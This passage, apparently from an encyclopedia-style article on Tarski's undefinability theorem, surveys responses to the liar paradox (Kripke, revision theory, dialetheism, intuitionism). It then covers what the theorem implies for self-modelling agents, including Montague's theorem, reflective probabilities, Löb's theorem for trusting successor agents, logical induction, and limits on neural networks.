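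Some statements need a level above all the finite ones. An example is the statement that every sentence is true in the series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true₁", and so on. Kripke complained in 1975 that nobody had properly worked out such levels, except in the special case that starts with arithmetic. That case now has a detailed theory. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2019), in *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth*, study truth predicates iterated into the transfinite. If the only axioms for these predicates are T-biconditionals, the resulting theories prove no new arithmetical statements, so they are consistent if arithmetic is.

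### Nixon and Dean

As an account of the English word "true", the hierarchy faces an obvious objection: English has one such word, not an infinite series. A defender can reply that "true" is ambiguous and that each speaker attaches an unspoken subscript to it. Kripke argued that speakers could not do this even if they tried. His example involves US President Richard Nixon and John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified against him in the Watergate scandal. Suppose Dean says:

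> All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false.

Dean's "false" needs a higher subscript than any that Nixon used. But Nixon may have said that somebody else told the truth about a third person's lies, and Dean has no way of knowing how many levels Nixon's remarks involve. If Dean chooses too low a subscript, his statement will not cover everything he means it to. Now suppose Nixon says:

> Everything Dean says about Watergate is false.

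Each man means his statement to cover the other's. Tarski's hierarchy doesn't allow this, because each statement would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet we can often work out who is right. If Dean has said anything else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's statement is false. If all of Nixon's other statements about Watergate are also false, Dean's statement is true.

Ordinary statements can be paradoxical when the facts are unfavourable. Suppose Jones's only remark about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Apart from one, Nixon's assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false. The remaining one is that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Jones is right, Nixon's remaining assertion is true, so most of Nixon's assertions are true and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, that assertion is false, so most of Nixon's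 assertions are false and Jones is right. The wording of Jones's remark doesn't show that it is paradoxical, so no rule of grammar could exclude exactly the paradoxical sentences.

Hilary Putnam, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raised a different objection, that one has to stand outside the whole hierarchy even to state that it exists. The sentence "Every language in the hierarchy has true sentences" seems plainly correct, but it belongs to no level. W. V. Quine defended the hierarchy as a reform of our concepts, comparing it to the Copernican revolution, and suggested that people might eventually find "true" without a subscript nonsensical. This does not answer Putnam, since the reformed language still could not express general statements about the hierarchy.

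A better reply for Tarski is that he had not offered an analysis of everyday speech. In 1944 he wrote that the problem of defining truth has a precise meaning only for languages "whose structure has been exactly specified", and that the best one can do for a natural language is to replace all or part of it with a similar language that has an exact structure. He added that the languages used in science do not need to contain their own truth predicates. This is a good defence of Tarski's definitions, which do what he intended for formalised languages, but it does not explain how Dean and Nixon can talk about each other's statements.

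### Kripke's construction

Kripke proposed a language with a single truth predicate, T, that applies to sentences containing T. He imagined teaching someone the word "true" by telling them that they may assert that a sentence is true exactly when they may assert the sentence, and deny that it is true exactly when they may deny the sentence. The learner can apply this rule first to "snow is white", then to "'snow is white' is true", and so on.

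To make this precise, Kripke let T be partly undefined, so that at any point it is true of some sentences, false of others and undefined for the rest. He evaluated compound sentences using rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. If A has no truth value, neither does "not A". "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value, and false only if both parts are false. A statement about everything is true if all its instances are true, false if at least one is false, and otherwise has no value.

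1. At stage 0, T is undefined for every sentence. Sentences without T, such as "7 + 5 = 12", have their usual values. So do a few sentences with T, such as "7 + 5 = 12 or T(⌜A⌝)", which is true whatever A is.
2. At stage 1, T is true of the sentences that were true at stage 0 and false of those that were false. "T(⌜7 + 5 = 12⌝)" is now true.
3. Each later stage treats the results of the previous stage in the same way. At stage 2 the sentence that attributes truth to "T(⌜7 + 5 = 12⌝)" becomes true.
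4. After all the finite stages comes stage ω, where T is true of everything it was true of at any earlier stage, and false of everything it was false of. The process then continues.

No stage changes a truth value assigned earlier. Kleene's rules never make a sentence true or false *because* another sentence lacks a value, so giving T more values can only give values to more sentences. The process must end, since the sentences of the language form a set and would run out if every stage gave values to new ones. Kripke calls the result a fixed point, at which T is true of exactly the true sentences and false of exactly the false ones. If the starting language is arithmetic, the process ends at the first ordinal that no computable ordering represents.

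This handles Nixon and Dean without subscripts. Suppose Dean has also said, truly, that there was a break-in. Suppose too that Nixon's other statements are all false and none of them mentions truth. The remark about the break-in is true at stage 0, so Nixon's statement about Dean is false at stage 1, and Dean's statement about Nixon is true at stage 2. The facts determine the stage at which each statement gets its value, and neither speaker needs to know it. The language can also express the finite part of Tarski's hierarchy. For example, "True₁" can mean "is true and does not contain T".

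The Liar sentence λ, which is "not T(⌜λ⌝)", has no value at any fixed point, because if it were true there it would also be false, and vice versa. Kripke calls only such sentences "paradoxical". "This sentence is true" also gets no value by the process above, but it is not paradoxical. If the process instead starts with T true of it, or with T false of it, the sentence keeps that value at the resulting fixed point.

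Tarski's theorem does not apply, because it assumes that exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true. Giving up this assumption has drawbacks. Neither "λ or not λ" nor the T-biconditional for λ has a truth value, although T(⌜λ⌝) and λ have the same status. Even "no sentence is both true and not true" has no truth value, because its instance for λ has none. Kripke showed that other rules for gaps also work. Under Bas van Fraassen's rule, a sentence is true if it would be true however one filled the gaps. Every theorem of classical logic then holds, but "λ or not λ" is true even though neither λ nor its negation is.

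### "The liar is not true"

Kripke's construction never makes λ true, so it seems correct to say that λ is not true. But the object language would express this as "not T(⌜λ⌝)", which is λ itself and has no truth value. The statement is correct only in the metalanguage in which Kripke describes the construction. Kripke acknowledged this problem, writing that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

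One can try to fix this by making T false of every sentence that it is not true of, which Kripke calls closing off the predicate. This makes "not T(⌜λ⌝)" true. That sentence is λ, so λ is true while T is false of it. T still describes truth in the language before the change, but it is not a truth predicate for the new language. The new language is classical, so Tarski's theorem applies to it, and its truth predicate must come from a metalanguage.

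Philosophers call this kind of recurrence the revenge of the liar. A theory classifies the Liar sentence as defective, and a new sentence uses that classification to produce another paradox. If Kripke's language had a predicate for lacking a truth value, "This sentence is false or has no truth value" would lead to a contradiction. Kripke kept such predicates in the metalanguage because he thought notions like "paradoxical" arise only when philosophers reflect on language. This is plausible for "paradoxical" but less so for "not true", which is ordinary English.

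Gaifman (1992) assigns truth values to particular inscriptions instead. Suppose someone writes "The sentence on line 1 is not true" on line 1 and again on line 2. On Gaifman's account, the first inscription has no truth value and the second is true. We can therefore correctly say that the liar is not true, much as Bradwardine distinguished his own utterance from Socrates'. The drawback is also similar, since two inscriptions of the same sentence, with the same reference, can differ in truth value.

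### True contradictions, revised guesses and intuitionistic logic

Graham Priest accepts the derivation and its conclusion that the Liar sentence is both true and not true. He keeps release and capture for every sentence and gives up the classical rule that a contradiction implies everything. This requires him to reject the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B. If A is both true and false, both premises can be true while B is only false. He also argues that the liar and the paradoxes of set theory share a structure, which he calls the inclosure schema, and should therefore have the same kind of solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other logicians dispute whether the schema captures all and only such paradoxes.

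Curry's paradox shows that Priest must give up more than this. Let C be "If C is true, then 1 + 1 = 3". Suppose C is true. By release, if C is true then 1 + 1 = 3, so 1 + 1 = 3. This proves that if C is true, then 1 + 1 = 3, which is what C states. By capture, C is true, so 1 + 1 = 3. The argument uses neither negation nor the rule about contradictions, so anyone who keeps both release and capture must also weaken the logic of "if". Priest also has a revenge problem. He cannot rule out that a sentence is false by calling it "not false", since on his view it might be both.

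Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap keep classical logic and drop the assumption that there is a fixed set of true sentences. Their revision theory treats truth as a circular concept and the T-biconditionals as rules for improving a guess about which sentences are true. One starts with any list of supposedly true sentences and evaluates every sentence with "true" meaning "on the list". The sentences that come out true form the next list. "Snow is white" is on every list after the first. The Liar sentence alternates between being on the list and off it, because it comes out false if it is on the current list and true if it is not. No list is therefore the final list of truths. At any single stage the T-biconditional for the Liar sentence is false, because it holds only between one list and the next.

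In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Nik Weaver (2025) argues for intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law of excluded middle. Dropping that law does not by itself block the liar paradox, so Weaver also restricts the T-biconditionals to meaningful sentences. Weaver argues that the Liar sentence cannot be meaningless, and that if it were meaningful there would be a rationally compelling proof that 0 = 1. Such a proof would follow in classical logic, where "not meaningless" implies "meaningful", but not in intuitionistic logic.

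Weaver does not accept as a general law that whatever we are rationally compelled to affirm is so. This blocks the objection that no compelling proof of 0 = 1 can exist, so the sentence must be meaningless after all, which would restore the contradiction. A serious drawback is that it leaves open the possibility of a compelling proof of 0 = 1. Weaver calls that possibility outrageous but points out that this does not make it false. The axioms are provably consistent, but they do not determine whether the Liar sentence is true. On Weaver's account, that question makes no sense until somebody has settled whether the sentence is meaningful.

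## What the theorem implies for agents that model themselves

An agent that reasons about itself needs some way to describe its own claims. If the agent's language and logic meet the conditions of Tarski's theorem, the theorem limits what that description can contain. It bears on whether the agent can have a complete truth-model, which is a representation, in its own language, of exactly which sentences of that language are true.

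### The argument from undefinability

1. The agent makes all its claims in one language, L.
2. L can describe its own sentences and express the substitution function.
3. L obeys classical logic.
4. A complete truth-model requires a formula T(x) of L for which every T-biconditional of L is true, including those for sentences that contain T(x).
5. By Tarski's theorem, L has no such formula, so the agent has no complete truth-model.

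The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of lines 1 to 4. An agent that can add vocabulary avoids line 1. It can define truth for its earlier language, as in Tarski's hierarchy, but not for its current one. An agent that reasons in Kripke's language avoids line 3, but it cannot correctly state that the Liar sentence is not true.

The theorem is consistent with an agent that believes all the truths of L and nothing else, but it implies that L has no formula meaning "x is one of this agent's beliefs", since that formula would define truth. The agent would be right about every sentence of L but unable to specify its own beliefs in L. If L includes arithmetic, no computer program could be such an agent, because arithmetic can describe what any program does.

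### What an agent can still represent

A program is a finite text, so a single number can encode it. A program can also be written to reconstruct its own text, by the same method that the diagonal lemma uses to construct a sentence that refers to its own Gödel number. An agent can therefore have a full copy of its own program and express questions about it, such as whether the program will ever print a certain sentence. The agent may be unable to answer some of these questions because of undecidability. The properties involved can be defined, but there is no general method for determining what has them.

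A list of stored beliefs is even easier to define. If the agent's beliefs have the Gödel numbers 14, 90 and 212, the formula "x = 14 or x = 90 or x = 212" defines the list. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not on the list", but no paradox follows. If the sentence is not on the list, it is a truth that the agent has not stored.

An agent's list of its own beliefs can go out of date. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives the example of an agent with exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe that it has exactly two beliefs, it has three, and the new one is false. If it had instead come to believe that it has at least two, the new belief would have been true.

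### Montague's theorem

Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, interprets Tarski's theorem as ruling out knowledge that is both correct and complete, and remarks that this never much worried AI researchers, who did not expect an agent to know everything. They worried more about a result Richard Montague published in 1963, which does not assume completeness.

Let K(x) mean "the agent knows x". Suppose a theory containing basic arithmetic proves "if K(⌜φ⌝) then φ" for every sentence φ, which makes K *factive*. Suppose also that whenever the theory proves φ, it proves K(⌜φ⌝).

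1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence β for which the theory proves "β if and only if not K(⌜β⌝)".
2. If K(⌜β⌝), then β, because K is factive, and so not K(⌜β⌝). The theory therefore proves "not K(⌜β⌝)".
3. By line 1, the theory proves β.
4. The theory therefore proves K(⌜β⌝), which contradicts line 2.

Factivity, the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, is the knowledge version of release, the half of the T-biconditionals that goes from "'φ' is true" to φ. The argument replaces the other half, capture, with the weaker assumption that the agent knows whatever the theory proves. The contradiction therefore arises even for an agent that doesn't know most truths.

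Richmond Thomason proved a similar result for belief in 1980. His agent may have false beliefs, but for each sentence, it believes that if it believes the sentence, the sentence is true. Bolander's result about introspection concerns an agent that believes basic arithmetic, believes whatever follows from its beliefs, and never believes both a sentence and its negation. The agent also always has a correct belief about whether it believes a given sentence. Let β be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not believe β". If the agent believes β, it believes that it does not believe β, and by introspection it also believes that it does, which is a contradiction. So it does not believe β. But then by introspection it believes that it does not believe β, which is equivalent to β, so it does believe β, which is again a contradiction.

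The agent with the stored list avoids this result because its beliefs do not include everything that follows from them. It can look up whether β is on the list without adding β to it. The same is true of real computers, so the theorem is mainly a problem for idealised theories of belief.

### Remedies for introspective agents

Many researchers responded to Montague by treating "the agent knows that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence in the way "not" does. The diagonal lemma then cannot be applied, because there is no formula K(x). But the agent can also no longer generalise about its knowledge. It cannot express "some of my beliefs are false", because that requires a variable ranging over beliefs.

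Perlis argued that the operator is safe only because of this weakness. A reasoner with common sense should be able to talk about the result of replacing one expression with another, as people do when they say "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have understood". Perlis showed that the contradictions return once a language with operators can express this.

Perlis's own remedy uses the fact that beliefs change. Introspection takes time, so an agent examines the beliefs it had a moment ago, whereas the usual theories treat these moments as one. Perlis looked for theories in which the agent can learn particular facts without giving up its general beliefs about how it reasons. This is a sensible treatment of the agent with two beliefs, but it helps less with truth, because the truths of arithmetic do not change while the agent thinks about them.

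Bolander keeps the predicate K and classical logic, but limits which sentences the principles about knowledge apply to. Some limit is needed even in ordinary cases, where nobody intends to construct a paradox. Suppose a robot has information about three blocks, and a user asks it to move a fourth, striped block. The robot should notice that it knows nothing about that block and ask where it is. It might store the sentence "For every x, if x is about the striped block, I do not know x", where a sentence is "about" the block if it contains the block's name. If the robot knows this sentence, the sentence is true. But the sentence itself contains the block's name, so it implies that the robot does not know it.

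Bolander finds such loops by drawing a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences its truth depends on. A sentence refers to itself, directly or indirectly, if a path leads from it back to itself. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque had shown in 1988 that the principles are consistent if they apply only to "regular" sentences, in which K attaches to particular named sentences and never to a variable. This restriction excludes the generalisations that made the predicate useful. Bolander proves consistency for a larger class, the "protected" sentences, which may generalise about knowledge as long as each generalisation covers only regular sentences. Even the T-biconditionals are consistent when restricted to this class.

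The robot can now store "I know no simple fact about the striped block". A simple fact is a basic statement, or the negation of one, that does not mention knowledge. The stored sentence mentions knowledge, so it is not a simple fact and does not apply to itself. However, some harmless statements fall outside the protected class. "I have no contradictory beliefs" is not protected, though "I have no contradictory regular beliefs" is. There is also no best choice of which sentences to protect. Bolander cites a 1992 result by Vann McGee that no machine can list the axioms of a largest consistent set of instances.

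### Probabilities in place of truth values

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed that an agent could describe its own degrees of belief instead of truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The agent assigns every sentence φ a probability p(φ). The assignment must be coherent, which means that it obeys the usual laws of probability and gives anything provable a probability of 1. The agent's language also has a symbol P that is meant to stand for p. The reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

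if a < p(φ) < b, then p(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

So if the agent's probability for rain is between 0.6 and 0.7, the agent is certain that it is between 0.6 and 0.7.

The sentence W, "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%", shows that the strict inequalities are essential. An agent with exact self-knowledge is certain whether its probability for W is below 0.3.

- If p(W) is below 0.3, the agent is certain of this. That is what W states, so p(W) = 1.
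- If p(W) is 0.3 or more, the agent is certain of that. It is then certain that W is false, so p(W) = 0.

Both cases are contradictory. Under the reflection principle, p(W) still cannot be below 0.3, as in the first case, and it cannot be above 0.3 either, but it can be exactly 0.3. The principle then makes the agent certain that p(W) is between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any other open interval around 0.3. It does not make the agent certain which side of 0.3 the value is on, because no open interval that ends at 0.3 contains 0.3. The agent assigns probability 0.3 to p(W) being below 0.3 and probability 0.7 to p(W) being 0.3 or higher.

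A more awkward case is G, "You assign this sentence a probability below 100%". If p(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain of this and so certain of G, which is a contradiction. So p(G) = 1, and the agent is certain of a false claim about itself, though the error is smaller than any positive rational number. The agent also cannot be certain of a general statement that its probabilities are coherent and obey the reflection principle. If it were, it could repeat the argument about G and conclude that P(⌜G⌝) is 1, while being certain that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1.

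The proof that a suitable p exists uses a fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani.

1. Start with a consistent theory that does not mention P. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments that give its axioms probability 1. A is compact, and any weighted average of two members of A is also in A.
2. For each p in A, collect all the statements "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" that are correct if P stands for p. Let f(p) be the set of assignments in A that give all these statements probability 1.
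3. f(p) is never empty. Take a model of the theory, interpret P as p, and give probability 1 to whatever is true in the model. Averages of members of f(p) also belong to f(p).
4. Suppose that p₁, p₂, … converge to p, that each qₙ belongs to f(pₙ), and that the qₙ converge to q. If p(φ) is strictly between a and b, then pₙ(φ) is too from some point on. So qₙ gives the corresponding statement probability 1 from that point on, and q does as well. Hence q belongs to f(p). This step would fail if the intervals included their endpoints.
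5. Kakutani's theorem now implies that some p belongs to f(p). That p obeys the reflection principle.

The result is elegant, but "loophole" overstates it. P describes the agent's beliefs, and a sentence with probability 0.3 may still be true or false. The paper acknowledges that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate. The proof also doesn't show how to compute P. A later post, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, considers probabilities that are reflective about the formula that defines them. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right values, although we may never be able to tell how close they are.

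Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* applies Kripke's construction to the same problem. Some sentences then get a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and for a badly behaved sentence that range may be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

### Trust in successors

A further problem motivated the 2013 proposal. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor, it would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same theory S, then S must prove "if φ is provable in S, then φ" for every relevant φ.

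Martin Löb showed in 1955 that S proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ. The proof resembles Curry's paradox, with "provable" in place of "true". Suppose S proves this conditional. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C equivalent to "if C is provable, then φ".

1. S can prove that if C is provable, then φ is provable. A proof of C yields a proof of "if C is provable, then φ", and also a proof that C is provable.
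2. With the supposition, S proves "if C is provable, then φ". That is equivalent to C, so S proves C.
3. S can therefore prove that C is provable, and φ follows by line 2.

So the agent cannot approve the successor's proofs in advance. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but if each generation does this, the theories keep getting weaker.

This problem differs from undefinability because provability in S can be defined in arithmetic, but Löb's theorem limits what S can prove about it. Adding a truth predicate would not remove the limit. If we add a Tarski-style truth predicate to the standard axioms of arithmetic and allow it in proofs by induction, the new theory can prove that everything the old one proves is true. But Löb's theorem also applies to the new theory, so an agent that uses it could trust an agent that uses the old theory, but still not one that uses the new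 theory.

The 2013 proposal did not solve the problem. It gave no way to compute the probabilities and no worked example of an agent using them to approve a successor.

Logical induction (2016) supplied an algorithm that treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Roughly, the prices must prevent any trader with limited risk and a polynomial-time strategy from making unlimited profits. For each day n, there is a sentence of the form "The price of this sentence on day n is below 30 cents". If the price stayed well below 30 cents, the sentences would be true and traders would profit by buying them. If it stayed well above, traders would profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 30 cents, much as p(W) does in the 2013 proposal, but now a program can compute it. The algorithm also comes to trust its own later prices, deferring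 to them when it has reason to expect them. This does not prove that a successor's actions are safe, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

### Do recent arguments about AI need undefinability?

Some recent papers apply Tarski's theorem to AI systems. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, considers a series of ever larger AI systems, each reasoning with a formal theory. A system "solves" an arithmetical sentence if its theory proves or refutes it. Majumdar concludes that every system leaves some sentence unsolved.

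The proof uses only J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version of the incompleteness theorem, which applies to any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and has axioms a machine can list. Tarski's theorem adds nothing, because the lack of a truth predicate is not an unsolved sentence. The proof also establishes less than the "permanent" limit Majumdar describes. If the first theory is basic arithmetic and each later theory adds the next true sentence in order of Gödel number, every theory in the series leaves some sentence unsolved, but each sentence gets solved at some stage. Some sentences would stay unsolved permanently if a machine could generate the whole series, but Majumdar does not assume this.

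*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify whether a system has general intelligence, even if the system itself runs the procedure. The argument appeals to Tarski's theorem and Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem is an undecidability result, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of input-output behaviour. This rules out a test that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular system, including a proof that the system finds for itself. Nor does it rule out a general test if there are finitely many tasks, a computer can simulate them and each system has limited running time, because one could then run each system on every task and compute its score.

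Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary* (2026), are clearer about which theorem they need. They ask for which kinds of sentence a machine could list all the true ones and nothing false. It can do this for sentences of the form "there is a number n such that …", where a computer can check the rest, by searching for an example and listing the sentence when it finds one. It can't do this for sentences of the form "for every number n, …", because one of them is equivalent to "the machine never lists this sentence". Like Gödel's unprovable sentence, it is true, but a machine that lists only truths can't list it.

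Cantone and colleagues prove that this second result is equivalent to a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and note that it arises well below the level at which Tarski's theorem applies. Arithmetic can define truth for all sentences of the form "for every number n, …", using one of the bounded truth predicates. But a machine cannot list the true ones, so undecidability limits a computer more tightly than undefinability does.

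### Trained neural networks

None of this shows that a trained neural network satisfies the premises. Majumdar assumes that the reasoning part of a system is a consistent theory with axioms that a machine can list. A language model does not come with a list of axioms, and it may assert a sentence in one conversation and deny it in the next. Rosser's and Löb's theorems don't apply to a language model without some rule for deciding which of its outputs count as theorems.

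The semantic version of Tarski's theorem is different, because it concerns a language, not the beliefs of whoever uses it. It holds whether the language's user is a consistent reasoner, an inconsistent one or a random process. But language models mostly use English, and the theorem does not directly apply to natural languages.

One can prove a limit on a network's answers about arithmetical truth without assuming that the network is consistent or has axioms. If its weights and settings are fixed so that it always gives the same answer when asked whether a given arithmetical sentence is true, a computer can calculate these answers. Arithmetic can therefore express "the network answers yes to sentence x", and the diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "the network does not answer yes to this sentence". The network is wrong if it answers yes to the resulting sentence, and otherwise it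 fails to identify a truth. The argument depends only on the network's answers, so it applies whether the network stores information about truth in sentences or in its weights.

Tarski's theorem implies that no neural network can judge every arithmetic sentence correctly, though hardly anyone would have expected one to. The result also has little practical significance. The proof constructs a sentence that the network misjudges, and written out in full, that sentence would have to include a description of the network with all its weights. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, it would be far too long to give to the model as a question.
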